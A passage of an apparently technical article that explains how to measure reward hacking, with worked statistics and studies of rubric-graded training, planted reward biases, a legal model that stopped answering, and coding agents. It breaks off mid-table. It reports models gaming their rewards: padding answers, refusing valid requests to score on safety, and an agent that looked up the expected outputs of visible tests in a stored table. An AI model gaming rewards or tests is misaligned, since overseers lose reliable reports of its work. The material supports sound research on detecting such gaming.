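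Neither result means that the losses were due to chance. McNemar's test compares losses with repairs, so it cannot detect losses that repairs offset. Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided version to detect falls in accuracy, and their results show that the number of changed verdicts is by itself a poor guide to whether accuracy fell. The 8-bit model changed 8.7 per cent of verdicts without losing accuracy. Another version, which used 8-bit numbers for the model's attention calculations and its stored record of earlier tokens, changed 9.0 per cent and lost 0.79 points of accuracy, a fall that would occur by chance about once in 60,000 trials. Kübler and colleagues point out that there is no principled number of changed verdicts to test against, because harmless changes to a model also alter some verdicts.

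The placebo comparison supplies that number. Take the 600 prompts on which the baseline's first answer was right, and compare the tuned model's answer with the baseline's other answer. If training changed nothing, each is equally likely to be the one that fails. In the table of control runs, the tuned model failed 105 and the baseline's other answer failed 48. Suppose both failed on 20 prompts. Then the tuned model alone failed on 85 and the baseline alone on 28, and the formula gives

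$$\chi^2=\frac{(57-1)^2}{113}=27.8.$$

This is strong evidence that the tuned model breaks more answers than resampling does. It does not show that the reward was responsible, which the control runs are meant to test.

The same test can compare models A and B. Suppose 40 prompts are losses among gains for both models, 60 only for A, and 20 only for B. The formula gives 19.0, so the difference in total losses is unlikely to be due to chance.

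### How many prompts

To plan a comparison, Kotawala uses a standard formula for the number of prompts needed to detect a difference $\delta$ between two rates measured on the same prompts:

$$N=\frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta})^2\,\sigma_D^2}{\delta^2}.$$

For a 5 per cent significance level and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, the squared term is about 7.85. The variance $\sigma_D^2$ equals the share of prompts on which exactly one model has the outcome, minus $\delta^2$. In Kotawala's example, the two models have accuracies of 65 and 60 per cent, with a correlation of 0.3 between their verdicts, and the comparison needs 1,028 prompts. Several common calculators are designed for separate samples. Multiplying their result for one sample by one minus the correlation gives 515, about half the number needed.

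Models A and B differ by 4 points in losses per prompt and disagree on 8 per cent of prompts, so 385 prompts would be enough to detect a difference of that size. Detecting a 1-point difference with the same level of disagreement would take about 6,270 prompts.

Conditional rates need more prompts because they exclude most of them. Estimating an at-risk loss rate of 24 per cent to within 5 points takes about 280 at-risk gains. In the worked example, 42 per cent of prompts were at-risk gains, so 670 prompts would be enough. The other model described with that example had only 12 at-risk gains per 1,000 prompts, so it would need more than 23,000 prompts. For such a model, it makes more sense to report the joint rate, which uses every prompt, and to have a person read the few losses.

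### What to report

- The eight counts for each model, from which readers can work out every rate and its denominator.
- The baseline, the sampling settings and the number of answers per prompt.
- The proxy, the threshold for a gain, and how much the score varies when the same answer is scored again.
- The judge, its error rates, and the share of baseline outputs that it flags.
- The same eight counts for a placebo comparison.
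- The share of prompts with a gain and the joint rate, next to any conditional rate.
- The number of outputs excluded from each model, and the rates with and without them.
- Intervals, and whether they treat related prompts as a group.
- The number of training runs, and the results of any control runs.

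## Evidence from models trained on rubric scores

Many tasks have no answer key. A developer who wants a model to give better medical advice can instead write a *rubric* for each question, which is a list of criteria that a good answer should meet, each with a weight. A second language model, the verifier, marks every criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the weighted share that it marks as met:

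$$R(x,y)=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the verifier marks it as met and 0 otherwise. Some rubrics also list faults, and an answer earns credit for avoiding them. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) names Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 as production models whose technical reports suggest some use of rubric-like criteria in training or data preparation, though the reports often give few details.

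Shan and Shao describe three ways for a model to satisfy a rubric's wording but miss its purpose. It can pad its answers to seem complete. It can sacrifice one criterion for another, for example by refusing valid requests to score well on safety. It can also repeat the rubric's words, such as "I have ensured safety", without doing what they describe.

A rubric reward is a sum of separate verdicts, so when the reward rises, an evaluator can see exactly which criteria gained credit and have a better judge check whether the answer meets those criteria.

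### Two verifiers and a panel

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI did this for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. They trained it by GRPO on either about 12,500 medical questions or 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric. The four main runs covered every combination of subject and verifier, and otherwise used the same training settings.

The reference panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and it never supplied a training reward. Mahmoud and colleagues chose the verifiers by comparing several candidates' verdicts with the panel's majority verdict on answers from the untrained model. The weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 83 per cent of medical criteria and 76 per cent of science criteria. The strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92 per cent in both subjects. The weak verifier is a realistic choice because it costs much less to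 run.

### The exploitation rate on five criteria

Their exploitation rate, whose formula appeared earlier, is the weighted share of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject. Suppose someone asks how to stop a nosebleed, and the rubric has these five invented criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Verifier, last checkpoint | Verifier, now | Panel models that accept it now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
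| Lean forward and pinch the soft part of the nose | 5 | met | met | 0 of 3 |
| Keep pinching for ten minutes | 3 | not met | met | 3 of 3 |
| See a doctor if it lasts over 30 minutes, and say why | 4 | not met | met | 0 of 3 |
| Ask about blood-thinning medicine | 2 | not met | met | 1 of 3 |
| Open with a reassuring sentence | 1 | met | not met | 0 of 3 |

The reward rose from 6/15 to 14/15. The new credits have a total weight of $3+4+2=9$, and the panel unanimously rejects only the one about seeing a doctor, so the exploitation rate is 4/9, or 44 per cent. If two of three rejections were enough to count a credit as wrong, the credit for asking about medicine would also count, and the rate would be 6/9, or 67 per cent.

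The largest mistake in the table is the credit for leaning forward, which the answer doesn't mention. It does not affect the rate because the verifier had already given that credit at the previous checkpoint. Of all the weight that the verifier now credits, the panel rejects 9/14, or 64 per cent. The published rates pool the criteria for 300 test prompts in each subject.

### What happened during training

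| Training verifier | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the weak-verifier runs, about two-thirds of newly earned medical credit and three-quarters of newly earned science credit was wrongly awarded, as judged unanimously by the panel. The strong verifier greatly reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

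Training with the weak verifier still improved the model for a while. In medicine, the reward calculated from the panel's verdicts rose from 0.25 before training to 0.38 at step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450. In science, it rose from 0.30 to 0.36, then fell to 0.35. Both models ended above their starting panel reward, so neither would count as reward hacking under Laidlaw's definition. Some new credits can be right even when the panel's reward is flat, because the model can lose as many valid credits as it gains, and the exploitation rate doesn't count lost credits.

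Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with the weak verifier on the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of the same model. These larger models earned more reward from the panel, but the exploitation rate (the share of new credits that were wrong) rose as much as it had in the smaller model. In both, it again started near 39 per cent and rose by about 25 points.

They also tested the medical models on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, using GPT-4.1 as the grader. The weak-verifier model's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450. (The paper puts this decline at 25 per cent of the gain, but these scores give 19 per cent.) The strong-verifier model reached 0.319 at step 350 and finished at 0.316. HealthBench uses different rubrics and a different grader, so errors peculiar to the panel cannot explain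 the weak-verifier model's decline.

### How much error was there before training

On the untrained model's medical answers, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3 per cent of criteria. The exploitation rate of 39 per cent at the first checkpoint does not by itself show a sudden jump from that figure, because the two have different denominators. The 10.3 per cent is a share of all criteria, including the many that the verifier marked as not met, while the 39 per cent is a share, by weight, of newly credited criteria only.

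A rough conversion is possible. In a separate analysis of 500 medical prompts, the untrained model satisfied about 29 per cent of the rubric weight. If that also holds for the panel's majority verdicts, GPT-4o-mini must have credited about

$$29-6.8+10.3\approx33\%$$

of criteria, where 6.8 per cent is the share that it wrongly rejected. About $10.3/33$, or 31 per cent, of its credits were therefore wrong before any training. Most of the apparent jump comes from the change of denominator. The panel rules differ as well, and in the opposite direction, since the 10.3 per cent uses a majority vote and the 39 per cent requires unanimity, which finds fewer errors.

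New credits are also likely to be less reliable than old ones even without training, because a criterion that the verifier rejected in one answer and accepted in the next is often a borderline case. A placebo comparison between two sets of answers from the untrained model would show the rate that borderline cases alone produce, but the paper does not include one. The increase from 39 to 65 per cent is therefore better evidence about the effect of training than either figure alone.

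### How the verifiers go wrong

The four runs produced 53,447 wrong credits. For each one, GPT-5.4 wrote a sentence explaining the verifier's mistake, and a smaller model sorted the sentences into types.

- In 36.0 per cent of cases, the criterion required several things and the answer contained only some of them. Crediting "lean forward and pinch" when the answer mentions only pinching is an example.
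- In 34.6 per cent, the verifier credited something that the answer left unsaid. It might infer a claim from the context, or accept a recommendation without the explanation that the criterion asked for.
- In 29.4 per cent, the answer was on the right topic or used a related concept but did not make the required claim.

The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. This suggests that training makes the model better at getting credit through ordinary checking errors, rather than leading it to discover a new trick partway through. It also suggests splitting compound criteria into single requirements before training, as a simple precaution. However, the classification depends on GPT-5.4, one of the panel members, and its instructions assumed that the verifier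 was wrong.

### The self-internalization gap

Calling three frontier models for every criterion at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no judge. They put the rubric $C$ in the model's own prompt, sample ten answers to each question, and then calculate how probable the same model finds those answers with and without the rubric in view:

$$\Delta=\text{average of }\big[\ell(y\mid x)-\ell(y\mid x,C)\big],$$

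where $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. If an answer averages −0.9 without the rubric and −0.6 with it, the difference is −0.3. The self-internalization gap $\Delta$ moves towards zero as the model's ordinary answers come to resemble the ones it writes when it can read the rubric. Those answers are a demanding target. Given the rubric, the untrained model already earned 0.75 from the panel in medicine, about twice what training with the weak verifier ever achieved without it.

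In all four runs, the gap closely followed the panel's reward, with correlations from 0.91 to 0.97. The timing of the peaks is more informative, because two curves that both rise early in training can easily be highly correlated. In every run, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel reward's peak, while the weak verifiers' own scores kept rising until the end or close to it. Across the three model sizes, stopping where the gap was closest to zero would have lost at most 0.13 points of panel reward on a 100-point scale, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for stopping where the verifier's score was highest.

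A developer can use the gap to decide when to stop training, but not to identify bad answers. Its usefulness also depends on how well the rubric describes the task, because the gap measures how closely the model behaves as if it had read the rubric.

### When the rubric leaves something out

In the medical run with the strong verifier, the verifier and the three-model panel largely agreed about which criteria the model met. Mahmoud and colleagues then had the panel compare the final model's answers with the untrained model's, once with the rubrics and once without. The panel preferred the final model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent when it didn't.

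Most of the rubrics' weight explains why. Of the medical rubric weight, 90.2 per cent rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, and only 8.6 per cent rewarded it for avoiding errors or unwanted content. Training raised satisfaction of the criteria about content from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, and satisfaction of those about avoiding faults fell slightly, from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. Answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. On a scale from 1 to 7, the rubric-free judges' ratings changed as follows:

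| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The exploitation rate cannot detect this loss, because the panel checks the same criteria as the verifier. If the trained model adds a false statement that no criterion mentions, every new credit remains valid. The self-internalization gap cannot detect the loss either, and in this run it kept improving almost to the end.

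The published counts do allow a version of the loss rate among gains that can detect it. On 432 of the 500 prompts, both sets of judges had a majority preference:

| | Without rubric: untrained better | Without rubric: trained better |
|---|---|---|
| With rubric: trained better | 304 | 69 |
| With rubric: untrained better | 51 | 8 |

If we count a rubric-based preference for the trained answer as a proxy gain, there were 373 gains, and the answer got worse in 304 of them (82 per cent). It also got worse on 51 of the other 59 prompts (86 per cent), so the rubric comparison was nearly useless for predicting which answer the same models would prefer without the rubric. On HealthBench prompts, with the physicians' rubrics, the answer got worse in 49 per cent of gains (237 of 487) and 74 per cent of the rest (170 of 231), so a win on those rubrics was at least some evidence of a better answer.

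However, the judges without rubrics were not neutral. Under their instructions, they had to rate conciseness, pay special attention to factual errors, and score a response that listed many items and got several wrong below a shorter one that was fully accurate. These instructions are defensible for medical advice, but they favor almost exactly the qualities in which the untrained model was better, and a different prompt might have given it a smaller advantage. The evidence on accuracy is also mixed. As the model met more of the content criteria for a given question, its answers contained more false claims, but the share of claims that were false did not change. Some of the loss therefore comes from longer answers, and a reader who wants thorough answers might mind it less than these judges did.

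The strong verifier still helped. In a comparison judged by GPT-5.4 alone, overall quality in medicine fell by 0.95 points with the strong verifier and 2.26 with the weak one. In science, it fell by 0.31 and 1.65 points, respectively.

### Is the panel right?

Mahmoud and colleagues call their exploitation rates lower bounds because they count a credit as wrong only when every panel model rejects it. That follows only if the panel's unanimous verdicts are nearly always right. They checked the panel against medical and science experts on about 3,200 criterion verdicts per subject, using an F1 score averaged over "pass" and "fail". In medicine, the unanimous verdict scored 80.5 and the individual panel models scored 79.7 to 80.9. Those scores are similar to agreement between human graders but still allow for many mistakes. The answers in this check also came from older GPT-4 models and were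 graded with different rubrics, so the panel could be more or less accurate on the trained models' answers.

GPT-OSS-120B, the strong verifier, scored 80.2 on the same medical test, about as well as the panel models. Agreement among the three panel models is some reason to trust them over the verifier, but part of the 15 to 21 per cent of "wrong" credits in the strong medical run may be the panel's error. The results for the weak verifier are more reliable, because it scored only 76.3 against the experts and a steady error rate in the panel would not by itself produce a rise of 26 points.

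The moving baseline is another weakness because it counts regained credits as new. Computing costs also limited each of the four settings to one training run, so nobody knows how much the rates would vary between runs.

### Training on part of the rubric

*Rubric Dropout*, published in August 2026 by another group of researchers, several of them also at Scale AI, compares a proxy judge's scores with a stronger judge's over the course of training. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, again on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini (the proxy) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (the stronger "gold" judge) graded the current model on benchmarks from outside the training data. The researchers tracked the *proxy–gold gap*, which is the difference between the two judges' scores, and the *overclaim fraction*, which is the share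 of all criteria that the proxy accepts and the gold judge rejects.

For the 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72 per cent and the gap between them widened from 29 to 44 points. On science questions, the gold score fell by more than 21 points from its peak. A constant bias in either judge would shift all of its scores equally, so it could not make the two curves move in opposite directions. The paper acknowledges that a bias that grows as the answers change could produce this pattern.

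The science decline is much steeper than the one Mahmoud and colleagues found with the same verifier, possibly because every late answer from this model hit the length limit. Some answers may have lost credit because they were cut off, which is still a failure for the user but a different one from fooling a judge.

At step 600, GPT-4o-mini, the proxy judge, accepted 87.7 per cent of the positive medical criteria. Criteria that it accepted but the gold judge rejected made up 41.5 per cent of all the positive criteria (the overclaim fraction), so 47 per cent of its acceptances were wrong. In science the share was 48 per cent. These figures include criteria that the trained model was credited with from the start, so they aren't failure rates among gains. Almost all the errors were wrong acceptances, since criteria that the proxy rejected and the gold judge accepted never made up more than 3.1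 per cent of the total. The gap between the two judges' acceptance rates is therefore almost equal to the overclaim fraction.

The proposed remedy removes a random part of each rubric at every training step. All the answers to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable, and evaluation always uses the full rubric. A trick that satisfies a single criterion then earns its reward only some of the time. The results for the largest model were:

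| | Best gold score | Average gold score, steps 400–600 | Overclaim fraction, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% | 40.4% |
| Medicine, half the criteria dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% | 37.2% |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5% | 50.4% | 37.3% |
| Science, half the criteria dropped | 69.8% | 57.4% | 29.5% |

Dropping criteria mostly slowed the decline and had little effect on the best score. A developer who could recognise the peak and stop training there would get most of the benefit without dropping criteria. Even with half the criteria dropped, 44 per cent of accepted medical criteria and 39 per cent of accepted science criteria were wrong at step 600.

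Some of the smaller improvements may be chance. The 4-billion-parameter medical model scored 23.2 per cent with the full rubric and 26.2 per cent with half of it dropped, an apparent gain of 3 points. But another run with half the rubric dropped scored 23.1 per cent, about the same as with the full rubric. The largest science model's 7-point improvement is more than twice the difference between those two half-rubric runs, so it is less likely to be chance, though it comes from a single run of each condition.

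The same caution applies to block dropout, a variant that groups criteria with similar wording and drops them together, so that a near-copy of a dropped criterion can't keep rewarding the same behaviour. Its gold score was 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than that of ordinary dropout in all six combinations of subject and model size. But the largest improvement is measured against the 23.1 per cent run, and block dropout would have scored slightly lower than the other run.

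### Planting a known bias

All of these results depend on a stronger model to say which credits were wrong. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid part of that problem by creating the flaw themselves. Their environment, CHERRL, adds a bonus to an ordinary rubric score whenever an answer has a certain irrelevant feature:

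$$\text{proxy reward}=\text{clean reward}+\alpha\, b,\qquad b\in\{0,1\}.$$

In the main experiments, $\alpha$ was 0.5. The feature was a set of favoured words, a blessing or polite closing phrase, praise of the answer itself, or a fixed format. Suppose a new version of an answer adds self-praise, but its clean reward drops from 0.8 to 0.4. Its proxy reward still rises from 0.8 to 0.9, even though the answer is worse. CHERRL records the clean reward and the bonus separately, so an evaluator could count pairs of answers like this, but Wang and colleagues report averages over training instead.

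Researchers trained Qwen3-4B on two sets of prompts, VerInstruct (following instructions) and HealthBench, with one planted bias per run. In six of the eight runs, the model learned the feature the bias favoured, and the proxy reward kept rising while the clean reward levelled off or fell. In the other two runs, it did not learn to use polite phrases on VerInstruct or the fixed format on HealthBench, perhaps because it rarely produced them by chance on those prompts.

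They date the onset of hacking to the earliest step at which two conditions both hold. The average gap between proxy and clean reward must reach a threshold set between 0.08 and 0.12, which means that 16 to 24 per cent of answers earn the 0.5 bonus. The feature must also appear in a minimum share of the highest-scoring answers, set between 15 and 30 per cent. They try twelve combinations of these thresholds, take the most common result as the onset, and report the full range.

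| Prompts | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Onset step (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 (478–492) |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 (460–466) |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 (301–443) |
| HealthBench | Favoured words | 0.91 | 91 (91–95) |
| HealthBench | Polite phrases | 1.02 | 68 (68–79) |
| VerInstruct | Favoured words | 1.09 | 116 (115–161) |

The odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. A value of 0.53 means the odds of self-praise were about half as high in successful answers as in unsuccessful ones. Features associated with success were generally learned sooner, presumably because training on the task reinforced them too. In the runs with the earliest onsets, answers with the feature were initially about as good as answers without it, so a failure rate calculated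 in those first steps would not have revealed a problem.

Neither condition for the onset requires the clean reward to fall, so the onset marks when the model has taken up the feature, whether or not its answers have got worse. An earlier onset did not mean more damage. The model rewarded for polite phrases took them up at step 68 and finished with a HealthBench score of 43.2, while the one rewarded for self-praise didn't start until step 460 and finished at 36.1. The untrained model scored 42.8, and a control trained on the clean reward alone scored 47.4. The polite-phrase bonus therefore lowered the final score by about 4 points relative to the control, which a comparison with the untrained model alone would not show.

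CHERRL's clean reward comes from a language model, Qwen3.5-27B, which has its own biases, and the planted biases are simpler than most real ones would be. Wang and colleagues did check by eye that the features were recognizable. Five of them labeled 120 answers without knowing which stage of training each came from, and all five gave the same label to 85.

They then used the known onsets to test whether a model could find them from the training logs, without access to the clean reward or the planted bias. Their best system was an agent that compares early and late answers and runs its own statistics. Its estimates for the six onsets were off by a total of 120 steps, 82 of them from the gradual format run. General-purpose coding agents were off by 198 to 420 steps. A simpler monitor, which read three answers at each of 16 fixed points in training, raised no alarm in three of the six runs.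 Showing it the proxy scores did not help.

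## Evidence from models trained on rules, tests and image scores

Some rewards come from simple programs that count words, run tests or read the text in an image. Their mistakes are usually easier to describe than those of a language model grading against a rubric, but training can exploit them just as thoroughly.

### A legal model that stopped answering

Sahoo and Shenk fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on yes-or-no questions from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks. The reward did not depend on whether an answer was right. It was

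$$r=1.0\,c+0.7\,j+0.3\,w,$$

where $c$, $j$ and $w$ are the answer's numbers of citations, legal jargon terms and words. Each is measured in standard deviations from the untuned model's average and capped at 3 in either direction. The instructions told the model to finish with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No", but the reward did not check for that line.

The baseline was the untuned model, and the judge was a program that compared the final line with an answer key. These are the results on 320 questions kept out of training, with the counts worked out from the published rates:

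| | Right | Wrong | No answer | Accuracy | Accuracy when answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 160 | 128 | 32 | 0.500 | 0.556 |
| After training | 23 | 12 | 285 | 0.072 | 0.657 |

The tuned model failed 141 of the 160 questions that the baseline had answered correctly (88 per cent), and correctly answered 4 that the baseline had failed. Average citations per answer rose from 0.06 to 0.61, jargon terms from 0.09 to 1.08, and length from 107 words to 193.

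The 88 per cent is the loss rate across all 160 questions that the baseline answered correctly. Sahoo and Shenk don't give the change in proxy reward for each question, so the loss rate among questions where the proxy rose can only be bounded. The tuned model kept only 19 of the baseline's correct answers, so if the proxy rose on 120 of the 160 questions, the model lost at least 101 of those 120, or 84 per cent. If the proxy rose on only 60, the loss rate among them would be at least 68 per cent. The large increase in length suggests that the proxy rose on most questions.

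The figure overstates how much legal ability was lost. When the untuned model answered, it was right 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Many of the 160 correct answers were probably lucky, and a model that guessed every time would get half of them wrong on a second attempt. Chance can't explain a split of 141 to 4, but most of the loss came from the model answering less often.

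Accuracy among answered questions rose from 55.6 to 65.7 per cent, but this is at most weak evidence that the model kept its legal reasoning ability, which is how Sahoo and Shenk treat it. The higher figure is based on about 35 answers, and its 95 per cent interval runs from 49 to 79 per cent. On a separate set of 84 questions, the same measure fell from 54 to 20 per cent, with only 5 questions answered after training.

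The collapse barely shows in their signed reward, which falls only from about 0.10 to 0.03. This reward scores a wrong answer −1 but a missing answer 0. If missing answers also scored −1, the average would fall from 0 to −0.86.

The other summary measures are of limited use. The Regret Gap reached nearly 2 during training and ended at 1.097. The rolling correlation ended at −0.020, but it uses only 128 answers at a time, so chance alone could produce anything between about −0.17 and 0.17. The correlation was already close to zero early in training, which undermines the Regret Gap's assumption that the two rewards rise together at first.

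### The answers that did not fit

The model could write at most 256 tokens in both training and evaluation. Its average answer grew from 136 tokens near the start of training to about 250 in the second half. The instructions put the yes or no at the very end, so many answers hit the limit before reaching it. The length reward kept rising up to about 308 words, or roughly 400 tokens, so the incentive to write longer answers continued past the limit.

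Sahoo and Shenk offer two explanations but cannot yet tell them apart. The model may have learned not to commit itself, or the final line may have been cut off. They prove that never answering is an optimal strategy under this reward, but the proof compares answers with the same citations, jargon and length, so by itself it shows only that leaving out the yes or no does not lower the reward.

The size of the rewards favours the second explanation, because training strongly rewarded longer answers and gave almost no reward for removing the last line. One standard deviation of length was about 67 words, so each extra word added about 0.0045 to the reward. Growing from 107 words to 193 added about 0.39, while replacing the two words of "Answer: Yes" with other text would have added about 0.01.

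Sahoo and Shenk left the obvious test, rerunning the tuned model with a larger limit, for future work. Han and Kim ran it in a related setting in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* (2026). They used three optimisers, programs that rewrite a model's instructions to raise a score, and did not change the model's weights. The model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had to answer questions from several paragraphs of text, and the score was the share of answers that exactly matched the key. The original instructions also asked for valid citations and an answer of at most 20 words, all inside a single block of structured data, but none of these requirements counted towards the score.

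The rewritten instructions led the model to reason aloud before giving its answer. With a limit of 200 tokens, 29.5 per cent of outputs ended before any answer appeared, compared with 0.7 per cent under the original instructions. When Han and Kim raised the limit to 1,024 tokens, every output contained an answer:

| | Original instructions | GEPA | MIPROv2 | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match, 200 tokens | 19.3% | 53.6% | 40.6% | 51.7% |
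| Exact match, 1,024 tokens | 19.3% | 62.2% | 63.9% | 54.9% |
| Net new citation faults, 200 tokens | | 22.3% | 41.6% | 10.7% |
| Net new citation faults, 1,024 tokens | | −3.6% | −3.3% | −2.2% |

The last two rows show newly faulty answers minus repaired ones, so a negative figure is an improvement. In a placebo comparison, two runs of the original instructions differed by at most 0.7 per cent on any requirement. The apparent damage to citations came almost entirely from the token limit.

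This makes truncation a more plausible explanation for the legal model too, but doesn't confirm it. Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped on its own once the length limit was high enough, but the legal model had filled the available length for most of its training and might have kept going under a higher limit.

Han and Kim compare outputs in pairs but do not report the rate of task failures among proxy gains, though their counts give an upper limit for citation faults. Across nine sets of rewritten instructions, 1,110 of 4,050 pairs (27 per cent) had a new citation fault. In all but 18 of those, the output contained no readable answer, so it could not have matched the key. Exact match improved on at least 790 pairs, so at most 18 of 790 gains, about 2 per cent, came with a new citation fault.

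Counting failures only among outputs whose proxy reward rose therefore leaves out nearly all the damage in this experiment. The same would not happen with the legal model, whose reward could rise even when the answer was incomplete. This failure rate can include truncated answers only if the proxy can reward them, which is another reason to report losses over all prompts as well.

### Rewarding the format alone

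In a small mathematics experiment, accuracy fell similarly even though the model did not leave answers out. A researcher trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with half a billion parameters, on 100 grade-school word problems. The only reward was for putting the final answer between the requested tags. Within 100 training steps, the share of outputs in the right format rose from 0.438 to 1.000 and accuracy fell from 0.228 to 0.025. Accuracy had already fallen to 0.060 by step 20.

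The baseline was the model before training. A program judged each output by comparing its last number with the answer key. The test used 50 problems, and the published fractions are consistent with eight answers per problem, or 400 in total. On that count, 91 answers were right before training and 10 afterwards, so the model lost at least 81 of its 91 correct answers, or 89 per cent.

In this case, the failure rate among gains can be calculated almost exactly. About 175 of the 400 outputs had the right format at the start and all of them had it at the end, so about 225 were proxy gains. At most 10 of those can be right, so the failure rate is at least about 96 per cent. The loss rates among gains are unknown because the published figures do not show how many of the 91 correct answers had the wrong format at the start.

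The model could learn the format without getting worse at arithmetic. In another run, where the reward weighted a correct answer at 0.7 and the format at 0.3, the format score rose from 0.390 to 0.838 and accuracy from 0.258 to 0.325. These are single runs of a very small model, so a different random seed might change the numbers considerably, though it probably wouldn't eliminate a fall as large as the one from 91 correct answers to 10.

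In the same experiment, the researcher trained another copy of the model to get the last number right. With random sampling, its accuracy rose from 0.265 to 0.325. When the model always picked its most probable token, a separate judge found 16 of 50 answers right, compared with 23 for the untrained model. The second comparison is too small to show a real decline, but the two sampling settings would lead an evaluator to opposite conclusions about the same training.

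### Visible and hidden tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that write whole programs, from a 1,500-line data parser to a 110,000-line operating-system kernel. An agent writes a program, runs visible tests, revises the program and repeats, while a search procedure decides which versions to build on. No model is fine-tuned. The proxy is the share of visible tests passed, and programs are judged on hidden tests that combine the features the visible tests check. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test might require both in one query.

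The paper's main measure is the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate. This measure doesn't use a baseline version of the program, and the visible and hidden tests differ, so it can't show how often the task failed among outputs whose reward rose. However, the paper describes one clear loss between two versions of a program. An agent building a C compiler first wrote a real one of 7,900 lines, which passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. A later version looked up the expected outputs of the visible tests in a stored table. It passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search selected it as the better program.

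Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the agent wrote features that worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35 per cent of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking, although they say the agent was not deliberately cheating.

A gap between the two pass rates can also appear without any optimisation against the visible tests. Zhao and colleagues tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision, using a different set of tests. It passed 97.8 per cent of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3 per cent of the hidden ones. Most of its failures were on invalid programs that it should have rejected. The paper presents this as reward hacking of the tests used to develop the compiler. Because the compiler was not optimised against SpecBench's visible tests, it also serves as a rough control, and its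 results suggest that harder or broader hidden tests can produce a gap of about 14 points on this task. The median gap for agents using one of the search methods was 55 points, so most of that gap still needs another explanation.

The gap tended to be larger for larger programs. Its 90th percentile rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in code, though program size explained only about a fifth of the variation. More search did not reliably close the gap. The gap rose late in the search under two of the three search methods and stayed flatter under the third, which always kept the best version found so far.

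The precise figures for growth with search steps, 26.4 per cent at step 10 and 57.8 per cent at step 100, come from an earlier study printed as an appendix to the paper. In that study, agents tried to speed up 43 kernels, which are small programs for graphics processors. The proxy was the speed of a kernel run by itself, and the true measure was the training speed of a whole model that used it. The baseline was the original kernel. In 73.8 per cent of runs, the proxy improved but the true measure did not. The share was 46.8 per cent on ten algorithm-design problems, where the proxy was a few visible test cases and the true measure was the full set.

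Both shares are calculated over all runs. If failure means no improvement in the true measure, the failure rate among runs in which the proxy improved must therefore be at least as high. For example, if the proxy had improved in 90 per cent of the kernel runs, the failure rate among those runs would be 82 per cent.

The increase with steps is harder to interpret. The paper describes the measure in one place as the percentage of reward hacking and in another as the gap between proxy success and real success. Under either description, it could rise just because more runs achieve a proxy gain as the search continues. Suppose the proxy had improved in 35 per cent of runs by step 10 and 77 per cent by step 100. If the two published figures are shares of all runs, three-quarters of the proxy gains would come without real success at both points, so later gains would be more numerous but no less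 trustworthy than early ones.

Some of these empty gains may not involve any exploit. If a kernel takes 2 per cent of training time, making it twice as fast saves 1 per cent, which variation between timings could hide. To tell a worthless speed-up from one too small to detect, an evaluator would need to know each kernel's share of the total time and how much repeated timings vary.

### Better lettering, worse pictures

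Image generators often misspell the words in signs and labels, so developers train them with a program that reads the image and compares the text with what the user asked for. In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open image model, this way. They compared it with the untuned model using other scoring programs, including ImageReward and HPSv3, which predict people's preferences, and GenEval, which checks whether an image has the right objects, colours and positions.

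| Training | Text accuracy (proxy) | GenEval | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.63 | 5.07 | 0.83 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
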